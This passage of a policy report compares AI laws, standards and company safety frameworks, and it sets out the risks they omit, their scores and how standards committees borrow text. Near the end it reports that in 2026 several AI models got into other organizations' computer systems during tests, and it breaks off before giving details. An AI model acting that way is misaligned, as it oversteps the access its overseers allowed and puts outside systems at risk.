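Some of the 24 types are also very broad. Cyberattacks and weapons form a single type, so a bank that mentions AI-written malware gets the same credit as one that mentions engineered biological viruses. Readers therefore can't tell from the data in this form whether documents cover cyberattacks but ignore weapons. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort risks into the 24 types the same way.

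### Reasonable omissions and worrying ones

Drafters sometimes leave a risk out for good reasons. AI welfare is the only risk that none of the 684 federal documents mentions, but a legislator who believes that current AI systems feel nothing has little reason to protect them. Slattery and colleagues think the subject deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out AI sentience, but people who disagree will see the omission as sensible.

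Laws that the AGORA archive generally leaves out may cover some of the missing risks. Environmental law applies to data centers, competition law limits monopolies, and copyright law protects some creative work.

Power centralization is the most worrying of the risks that laws, standards and guidelines may leave out. The experts rated it among the five most severe risks for 2025 to 2030, but only 21 of the 684 federal documents mention it, and none of the 200 companies acknowledged it. Competition law covers part of the problem, but it deals mainly with markets, while the MIT definition includes power held by any group that controls advanced AI. Multi-agent risks are probably left out too, since companies now use AI agents widely and lawmakers are unlikely to have anticipated how these agents affect each other when they wrote general laws.

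These results are evidence against a technical framing of risk being the main cause of shared omissions, since such a framing should leave out the risks that are hard to measure. Only 6% of the federal documents mention environmental harm, even though a data center's electricity use is easy to measure. Governance failure and competitive dynamics are much harder to measure, and both appear in more than a third of the documents.

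Franklin's explanation fits better. The matrix suggests that instruments concentrate on risks that institutions can already address with tools such as safety tests and disclosure rules. Job losses are measurable, but dealing with them would require labor ministries, schools and welfare agencies to work together. Hung and colleagues similarly find that the gaps tend to fall where harm is indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it. This pattern points to limits on what each body can do as the cause, although the scores cannot rule out borrowed text or a shared professional culture.

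### Mentioning a risk and dealing with it

A filled cell can also be misleading, because only 30% of the risk mentions in the federal documents come with a clear description of measures. Security weaknesses are the most mentioned risk, but only 73 of the 332 documents that mention them describe measures in detail.

Even documents that discuss security can have flaws. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) audited NIST's framework, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security if followed exactly as written. Four industry experts then checked the findings. The researchers agreed closely, with scores between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

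The audit found 136 problems. Many came from instructions that omit the steps needed to carry them out securely, or from wording so vague that two organizations could read it in opposite ways. The audit concludes that NIST's framework leaves 69% of the identified risks unaddressed and that the UK toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk problems unresolved.

These percentages are shares of the problems that the auditors found in each text, not of all the security risks an AI system might face, so they don't show that NIST omitted 69% of what is known about AI security. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UK and EU documents, which were written to protect rights and promote trustworthy AI, not to serve as security standards. The auditors accept this, but they say that many organizations use all three documents as security guides anyway. If researchers recorded only whether a document mentions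 security, they could count all three as covering it, even though a company that followed them might still not know how to protect its system.

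## What company safety frameworks have in common and what they all lack

AI developers' own safety frameworks cover only a few dangers, but usually in some detail. They describe how capable a model has to become before the company must act, and what the company will do then. Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025. Researchers have scored all twelve against the same criteria, so we can see how much they cover together and what they all leave out.

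### Dangers, thresholds, tests and safeguards

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

A typical framework starts with a short list of dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the risk would become severe. It tests its models for that ability, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards against misuse and tightens security to prevent theft of the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, it holds back the release or stops development.

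OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering for one without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well.

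All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe security against theft. Only nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. A dangerous model can look safe if testers skip this last step.

METR also lists the dangers in each framework, which gives these counts:

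| Danger | Frameworks that include it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | All except Naver |
| AI that speeds up AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control, misalignment or advanced autonomy | 5 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
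| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |

The companies agree most about the danger of people misusing a model to attack others. They agree much less about what a model might do on its own, and hardly any of them include manipulation. Cohere's list is unusual in covering malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination but not biological weapons.

### How much the twelve frameworks cover together

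Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework does not mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment, and firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

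The researchers also calculated a *peer ceiling*, the score of an imaginary framework that copies the best treatment of each criterion from whichever company has it. If company i scores s(i, j) on criterion j, and that criterion has weight w(j), then

peer ceiling = Σ w(j) × max s(i, j)

where the maximum is over the twelve companies and the sum is over the 65 criteria. If every score were either 0% or 100%, this would be exactly the combined coverage of the twelve documents. It comes to 54%.

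| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Two extreme cases help in judging the 54%. If one company had the best score on every criterion, the ceiling would be that company's overall score, 34%. At the other extreme, each company would either fully meet a criterion or ignore it, with a chance of meeting it equal to its overall score, and the companies' omissions would be independent. The chance that all twelve would miss a given criterion would then be 0.66 × 0.67 × 0.76 and so on down to 0.92 for Cohere, or about 7%, so the ceiling would be about 93%. The actual 54% is only a third of the way from 34% to 93%.

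This comparison exaggerates how far the omissions coincide, because most of the real scores are partial. If all twelve companies treat a subject vaguely, the highest score for it is still partial, even though no company has omitted it. The 54% therefore reflects shared vagueness as well as shared omissions. It also has smaller errors in both directions. Taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select those where the scorers were generous, which pushes the figure up. But where two companies each meet a different half of a criterion, the figure is too low because it counts only one half.

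Each framework applies only to its own company, so somebody harmed by a Cohere model gets no benefit from Anthropic's better framework. The ceiling is more useful for showing what companies could copy from each other. Only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a formal management committee for AI risk. Only Anthropic clearly describes an oversight body outside its board of directors. Amazon spends nearly three pages on security, while xAI and Naver give no details about it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that lead in model capabilities.

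People often defend the low scores by pointing out that the field is young, and the researchers readily agree that it is. This is a good explanation for the scores in risk analysis, where the ceiling is only 39% and the necessary methods may not exist yet, but a poor one for those in governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and the 75% ceiling for governance means that AI companies have already written many of the provisions their competitors lack.

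The frameworks' newness also doesn't explain why companies remove details and commitments from them. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research used to give a doubling of the pace of progress as an example. In 2025 the company replaced it with a threshold about "substantially accelerating" progress. The same year, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The companies may have kept the stricter practices internally, but they did not explain the changes.

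A more serious objection is that SaferAI wrote the criteria, chose the weights and did the scoring. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. One researcher scored each area first and two others reviewed the results, which is weaker than having two people score everything separately. Different criteria can also change the ranking a lot. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts research and other practices, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

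The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The scores are more reliable on criteria where every company is at or near zero, because a zero means the subject does not appear in the text, which anyone can check.

### What is weak in every framework

The table gives the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on some of the weakest items.

| Item | Highest score |
|---|---|
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% |
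| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk before release | 10% |
| An acceptable level of risk that combines probability and severity | 10% |
| A numerical standard for safeguards against misuse | 10% |
| Measures against loss of control | 30% |

OpenAI comes closer than most to defining the harm it wants to prevent, describing it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Aviation regulators, by comparison, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

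The most important shared omission is a search for unknown risks. Without one, a company has no planned way to discover which risks are missing from its list. Nine of the twelve companies score zero on this item. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA come closest, as their frameworks contain hints that testing might reveal new risks. Meta and Cohere do somewhat better at watching for new risks after release.

OpenAI, at least, was aware of the problem. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, it acknowledged that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a dedicated workstream for adding new ones. The 2025 version has no equivalent, but this is an omission rather than a blind spot.

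Companies may also do safety work that their frameworks don't promise. In 2022 Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for any harmful behavior instead of checking for known ones. It got no credit for this because its framework doesn't commit to continuing it. The scores can also be too generous, as when xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised. All twelve frameworks lack a commitment to search for unknown risks, and the scores don't measure how many companies do so anyway. The commitment still matters because California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but a company can drop a practice that its framework doesn't include without violating the framework.

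In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A company should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for the ones it can't detect yet. They reviewed five frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that allowance for dangers companies can't yet detect was largely missing. In its framework, for instance, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had left no substantial threat unexamined, but set aside highly persuasive AI because nobody understood that danger well enough.

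Collman and his co-authors, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want companies to estimate the total risk, including risks that nobody has identified. They expect an honest estimate to be alarming because they believe that building superintelligence with current knowledge would most likely end in disaster. They accept that any such figure would be a guess, and it would be an especially weak one for unidentified risks. A commitment to search for new risks would be much easier to write and check.

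### OpenAI's framework and the MIT risk list

The twelve frameworks look even narrower against a general list of AI risks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025) compares OpenAI's framework with the MIT list of 24 types of risk. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues concluded that it does not prioritize 21 of the 24 types for evaluation. For three of those 21, including misalignment, OpenAI asks for some research but no systematic evaluation. The framework also has gaps within the three types it does prioritize, such as lethal autonomous weapons.

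Some of this criticism is unfair to OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only new risks of severe harm, so readers shouldn't expect it to address ordinary bias or false information. OpenAI tests for those separately. When it released its o3 and o4-mini models, it reported tests for hallucinations, fairness and deception, among other things.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is severe, plausible, measurable, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Experts rated power centralization among the most severe risks, but it could fail several of the other conditions because it is hard to measure, happens gradually and did not begin with AI.

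OpenAI's condition that a risk be measurable is a clear example of a technical framing of risk, for which the US federal documents gave little support. But this condition cannot fully explain why OpenAI's list of risks is short, because Meta has nearly the same conditions without that one, and its 2025 list was just as short, covering only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The condition that harm be instantaneous or irremediable may exclude more risks, since it can rule out damage that builds up slowly enough to correct.

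The paper's title overstates what its argument shows. Coggins and colleagues reasonably point out that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the safety advisory group's recommendations. They also argue that the framework cannot demand anything because it is just a PDF file, but the same argument would apply to most laws. OpenAI does use the framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. Cyberattacks are one of the framework's three tracked categories, and a model with an equally serious ability outside those categories would not have crossed any threshold.

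### How the frameworks compare with formal standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five company frameworks with international standards, including ISO 31000 on risk management and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The companies mostly start from a fixed list of dangers and give little detail about how they chose it. The standards have almost the opposite weakness, because they set out a procedure for finding risks but contain no such list. The procedure includes considering the sources of a risk, the people it might affect and the limits of current knowledge.

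Each approach covers some of what the other leaves out. The standards require an organization to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, while the companies rarely connect their test results to either. The companies use simple early tests that trigger deeper ones, and some have outsiders test their models or safeguards, but general risk standards rarely include these measures. If Littlewood and Miller's model applies here, a company that followed a standard as well as its own framework should miss fewer risks than one that followed two similar frameworks.

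A company that follows the standard's instruction to look for unknown risks might still not know how to find them. Engineers in other industries have established techniques for finding hazards, such as working backwards from an accident to its possible causes. But Ziosi and colleagues note that there has been little research on whether these techniques work for the most advanced AI, especially for discovering new risks.

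The comparison is not fully independent of the other evidence. Several people from SaferAI helped write it, as did Peter Slattery, who led the work on the MIT list.

### What companies changed in 2026

Several of these frameworks have since changed, and one common gap has narrowed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reviews nine companies using evidence up to 3 June. By then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had revised their frameworks, and Meta had published a longer one. OpenAI had not changed its Preparedness Framework, but on 28 May it added a second document that, according to OpenAI (2026), explains how its practices align with the new legal requirements in California and the EU. The latest version of xAI's framework in the index dates from August 2025.

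| Company | Main document in 2026 | Change in the dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, updated in March | Includes manipulation, sabotage and loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April | Keeps manipulation and misalignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April | Adds loss of control |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May | Includes manipulation and loss of control |

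In METR's December 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind was the only one of these four companies with manipulation on its list. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added it. The most likely reason is the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to always consider four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same four on its contents page.

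A common influence has therefore reduced the number of omissions, which can happen in Salako and Strigini's model. It has also made the lists more alike, so a fifth serious danger could be missing from all of them. The Code provides some protection against this. Signatories must follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, and their tests should include open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behavior.

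The companies' own provisions for finding unknown risks have improved less. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risks, but gives no method. Meta says it will examine whether models with new capabilities could create new risks. Anthropic reviews research, consults experts and monitors released models, but neither of its documents describes how to look for new kinds of risk before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no process specifically for finding unknown risks.

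Thresholds are also still rarely numerical, and independent oversight remains weak. The institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-, and xAI's a D. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had no framework of their own. The panel graded independently, but the institute took its indicators for this area from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, so it is unsurprising that both found similar gaps.

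The frameworks have become weaker on pausing. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or abandoned earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic explained at length why it removed its commitment to pause even if others do not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. SB 53 still lets developers decide whether to promise to pause.

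Some of the weaker commitments now depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system, but it must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Such clauses are understandable, since a pause by one careful developer may achieve little if the others continue. But they also mean that if one company releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, several others could weaken theirs.

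## Who writes the standards and which texts they borrow from

Anthropic and OpenAI probably both added manipulation to their frameworks because the EU's Code of Practice required it. Many other AI safety instruments are also connected, either because they reuse the same definitions and methods or because the same people work on several of them. Ten instruments may therefore represent far fewer than ten separate attempts to work out what could go wrong.

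### Where the texts come from

The most widely reused text is the definition of an AI system in a 2019 recommendation on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* gives it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* adapted this definition in 2023, along with one from ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology. OECD members approved a revised definition that November. The EU's AI Act follows the revision closely, and California's SB 53 combines it with NIST's phrase "engineered or machine-based".

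The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system assumed that humans define the system's objectives, and its list of outputs left out text and images. These weaknesses could have spread to the texts that borrowed it, but NIST removed the words "human-defined" and turned the outputs into examples, and the OECD later added "content" to them. Borrowers can therefore correct a text as well as copy it. One remaining weakness is that these definitions cover AI systems, while definitions of an AI model are rarer and usually refer back to a system. For example, SB 53, a law about models, defines a model as a type of system.

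Much AI risk management is based on ISO 31000. The AI version, ISO/IEC 23894, keeps its structure, according to a crosswalk (a table that matches the parts of two documents) published by NIST. NIST copied its definition of risk management word for word from ISO 31000, but took its account of how to measure harm from a US government circular.

Another crosswalk from NIST matches its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. For example, it pairs NIST's provision on regular reviews of risk management with ISO clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. Any two careful groups might ask for regular reviews, so this match is not evidence of copying. Crosswalks make it easier for a company to count work done for one document toward another, but they can't reveal shared omissions, because a subject missing from both documents has no entry in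 the table.

European committees borrow from international ones under formal agreements. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that these agreements give priority to international standards that meet European legal and market needs. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted directly from IEC. The scope text in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* requires JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act standards, to consider adopting the work of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones.

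Company safety frameworks derive from a proposal that METR, then called ARC Evals, made in September 2023. Anthropic released the first such policy that month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess and reduce severe risks from their models. According to METR, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies. The Code of Practice and SB 53 followed in 2025.

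In the family tree below, each indented text draws on the one above it.

- OECD definition of an AI system (2019)
  - NIST's AI framework (2023)
  - Revised OECD definition (2023)
    - EU AI Act (2024)
    - SB 53 (2025), which also uses NIST's wording
- ISO 31000 on risk management (2018)
  - ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk (2023)
  - NIST's AI framework (2023), in part
- ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management (2023)
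  - EN ISO/IEC 42001 (2026), with no technical changes
  - EN 18286 on quality management (2026), in part
- METR's proposal for scaling policies (2023)
  - Policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2023–2024)
    - Seoul commitments (2024)
      - Other companies' frameworks (2024–2025)
      - Code of Practice and SB 53 (2025)

NIST names its sources, so those links are more certain than the last one, from Seoul to law. The main evidence for that link is similar content and timing.

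The first three groups in the tree mostly passed on definitions and procedures. Borrowing from ISO 31000 can therefore explain why several instruments take the same approach to risk, but it doesn't directly explain why so many of them leave out power centralization. Company frameworks could also pass on a list of dangers, since the first three frameworks already included the biological weapons and cyberattacks that appear in nearly all the later ones.

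### Who sits on the committees

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members, and its code of conduct limits what they can reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people who said they took part or whose colleagues said they did.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
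| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. The list is incomplete, since the Commission knew of more than 200 experts at the time. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants may be more eager than civil servants to advertise their work on it.

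The European Commission has given two answers about who writes the standards, and they seem to conflict. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority and defended this as natural for highly technical standards. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025.

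Both answers could be right if the questionnaire counted consultants as independents. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 45% of people came from neither corporations nor consultancies, and adding the consultants raises this to 62%. The Commission's reply gives neither a response rate nor a definition of "independent". The committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, so the Commission could not check affiliations there.

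CEN and CENELEC also answered the Ombudsman, in an annex to the Commission's reply. They pointed to the public enquiry on each draft, a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, but gave no membership figures. In April 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that access to minutes and membership remained an important issue. The inquiry ended in November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record for the reply by the European Commission (2026).

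Some national committees publish their member lists, which are better evidence than LinkedIn. These committees matter because national delegations vote on the European drafts. More than half of the British AI committee's 89 members came from industry, and two came from civil society. In the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry. Large companies can also join committees in several countries. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realizing that they "all have the same line manager".

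Headcounts may therefore understate the influence of large companies, but other groups hold some important positions. An organization for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards, and trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The EU also pays organizations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment to take part in standardization, though they cannot vote.

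The environmental organization seems to follow the AI work but takes little part in technical discussions. A lack of EU money is unlikely to be the whole reason, since its EU operating grant for all standardization work averages €833,000 a year, more than twice the unions' €366,000. The AI Act standards mainly concern health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of who attends the meetings, so the organization's limited participation does not necessarily explain why AI rules rarely cover environmental harm.

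Less information is available about SC 42, the international committee. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a Huawei vice president chaired it and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Seven of its standards had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies.

The two committees also share members. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42 and was also the editor for the same subject at JTC 21. Many other corporate experts attend both, while the consumer and worker organizations at JTC 21 have no automatic right to join SC 42. Sharing an editor makes the two committees less likely to catch something one person overlooked than their separate names suggest.

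Companies can shape a text before discussion begins. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame". Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw warn that well-resourced companies can influence standards in their own commercial interest, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. If they are right, some omissions are deliberate but not acknowledged as such.

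### Hagendorff's link between authors and omissions

The idea that AI guidelines omit things because of who writes them predates most current standards. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 ethics guidelines. About 80% covered accountability, privacy and fairness. Few dealt with the political abuse of AI or its hidden social and environmental harms, such as badly paid data labelling.

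Hagendorff offered two explanations. The first was that engineers can turn privacy or fairness into a mathematical condition and build it into software, which is much harder to do with care or social responsibility. Second, drawing on feminist ethics, he argued that the guidelines reflected a typically male way of thinking about rules and rights, and neglected care and relationships. Women were about 42% of the authors he could identify, or 31% without four reports from AI Now, an institute led by women. The share was lowest, at about 8%, in a guideline from a research community that concentrated on technical solutions.

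The comparison can't show that gender caused the omissions. AI Now studies the social consequences of technology, so its authors differed from the technical group in profession as well as gender, and either difference could explain what each group wrote about. Hagendorff also compared finished texts and had no record of what the authors had considered and rejected. Still, part of the pattern has lasted, and AI rules continue to cover privacy often and environmental harm rarely.

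### How a technical framing narrows the subject

Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) draw an unusually clear line between technical and social risks in *ASTRA*, an Indian framework. They count something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Biased lending decisions qualify because better training data might help. They exclude job disruption, addiction and the weakening of people's thinking skills as beyond their "technical scope", even though they consider some of these among the gravest threats from AI.

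This exclusion is clear, but the framework's own test doesn't fully support it. A developer could release a less addictive version of a chatbot, so addiction should arguably count as a safety risk under that test. Even a scope described as technical can depend on a judgment about which problems engineers are responsible for.

The same framework includes caste-based bias, a risk that Aggarwal and colleagues say Western lists lack. They note that many Indians use initials to hide their caste, which creates privacy problems that a Western checklist might not anticipate. They used the MIT risk list as a template, so researchers from another country added a risk to a borrowed structure while keeping its scope technical. The MIT list has a category for unfair discrimination, which could include caste without prompting a reader to think of it, so whether the list omits caste depends on the level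 of detail.

Rules for reviewing standards can also impose a technical framing, whoever writes the drafts. The European Commission plans to review the AI Act standards against an existing checklist. Under that checklist, tests must be reproducible, compliance must be objectively verifiable, and requirements must apply to a product's design and properties rather than its maker's competence or resources.

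Some omissions that seem to come from framing may instead reflect a document's age. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards address narrow systems and predate the rise of general-purpose ones. These standards call for a company to state what its system is for, which is easy for software that reads X-rays but much harder for a model that can write poems, code and legal letters. Two committees that finished their work before such models became common could have missed the same problems without sharing a text, a profession or a framing.

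The most important difference in framing is whose risk counts. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority on content.

Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year, costing them €2,000 each, or €2 million in total. If only ten of them sue and each wins €20,000, the company loses €200,000. Correcting the software for €500,000 is worthwhile if the company counts the applicants' losses, but not if it counts only its own.

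The European Commission objected to ISO/IEC 42001, saying that ISO understands risk as organizational, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This criticism is somewhat harsh, because the standard also requires an assessment of how an AI system affects individuals and society. A company could also make fairness one of its objectives, but the standard leaves much of that choice to the company.

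People who work on business and human rights have for years had a method for comparing harms. Under the United Nations' guiding principles, severity depends on how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right, and benefits do not cancel harms. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, point out that neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework cites these principles or the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The AI Act does protect fundamental rights, and NIST's framework counts harm to individuals, communities and the planet, but the drafters did not use this method to compare such harms.

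Four of the paper's five authors worked at Google when they contributed to it, but Allison-Hope and colleagues also had expertise in human rights and responsible business. That expertise may have influenced what they noticed more than their employer did, so it is risky to predict what people will notice from their employer alone.

### Two theories of why separate organizations converge

Sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organizations in the same field become alike. They called the process *institutional isomorphism* and described three pressures behind it. Coercive pressure on an organization comes from laws and from other organizations it depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy a respected peer when they don't know what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share an education and move between employers.

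Each pressure would make AI safety instruments alike in a different way. Coercion should make documents more alike after a new rule, mainly on the subjects the rule names. Companies' adoption of the Code's four risks fits this pattern well. If organizations copy their peers, later documents should resemble the first ones, including choices that made sense only for the first authors. The spread of company frameworks from three developers to twelve is a plausible example of such copying. Professional norms should produce similar documents even where there is no common law or model text.

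Political scientist Peter Haas proposed a different explanation, most fully in 1992, based on the *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, what counts as good evidence and what governments should do. Haas had studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, where countries supported stronger pollution controls after marine scientists gained influence in their governments. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that instruments will agree when the same network advises the people who write them, and will leave out harms that are not part of the network's view of the problem.

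AI safety seems to have at least two such networks. One includes METR, the leading developers, and researchers concerned about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The other is older and includes the OECD, ISO and NIST. The company frameworks list dangers while the standards set out general procedures, which is roughly the difference Haas's theory would predict.

The networks overlap, however. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* has 29 authors, including people from SaferAI and Peter Slattery of the MIT team. It organizes its review of frontier AI around the stages in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. People who work in more than one group can spread mistaken assumptions between them as easily as warnings.

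The theories differ on motives. Under DiMaggio and Powell's theory of isomorphism, an organization may adopt a safety policy because respectable companies have one, whether or not its staff believe in it, while members of Haas's networks act on what they believe. When four companies weakened their promises to pause in 2026, competition was a more obvious reason than any new scientific agreement that pauses were unnecessary. That episode fits isomorphism better, although one episode can't show which theory better explains the field as a whole.

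Neither theory easily explains why company frameworks and general laws both neglect power centralization. The two networks might share a deeper assumption, or perhaps no company or agency thinks it has the authority to deal with the subject.

### Which causes the evidence can separate

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest this history comes to an experiment, because two committees, SC 42 and JTC 21, considered the same text. According to an expert who sat on both, large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use it as the AI Act's quality management standard. The expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the ISO concept of risk until it came up at JTC 21. After an argument that delayed the work by more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, which led to EN 18286.

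If this account is accurate, SC 42 may have had a blind spot. But the account rests on one anonymous source, and other members may have thought a management standard should be about the organization. The episode also shows that a committee can reject a text's assumptions even when it is under pressure to borrow from that text.

Comparing JTC 21 with SC 42 can't show why JTC 21 noticed the problem, because the committees differed in both professional culture and assignment. JTC 21's members were more varied, but it also had to satisfy a law, which the Commission was interpreting for it. A committee with SC 42's exact membership might have reached the same conclusion if given the same assignment.

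Published standards often show which text was borrowed and where the drafters' authority was limited, but a record of the discussion is needed to tell whether a hazard was left out because of culture, technical framing or commercial interest. If the minutes showed that a trade unionist had raised the hazard and the engineers had called it untestable, that would point to technical framing. If a company had objected to the cost, commercial interest would be the better explanation.

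CEN and CENELEC keep their preparatory documents from the public, and the European Commission argues that releasing them would harm the two organisations' commercial interests. Researchers outside the committees can trace where a text came from and estimate who attended the meetings, but they usually can't find out what the participants noticed.

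## Exclusions written into scope clauses, and the testing incidents of 2026

Outsiders can rarely find out what a committee noticed, but they can read what it chose to exclude. Most instruments have a scope clause that defines what activities the rules cover and often lists exceptions. Some of these clauses exclude research and testing before release. That exclusion became important in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their AI models had got into other organizations' computer systems during tests.

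### Six instruments compared

Two of the six instruments in the table have not appeared earlier in this report. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, regulates the largest AI developers in much the same way as California's SB 53, so the two share a row.

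| Instrument | Military and national security use | Research and testing before release | Use inside the developer | Harms short of a catastrophe |
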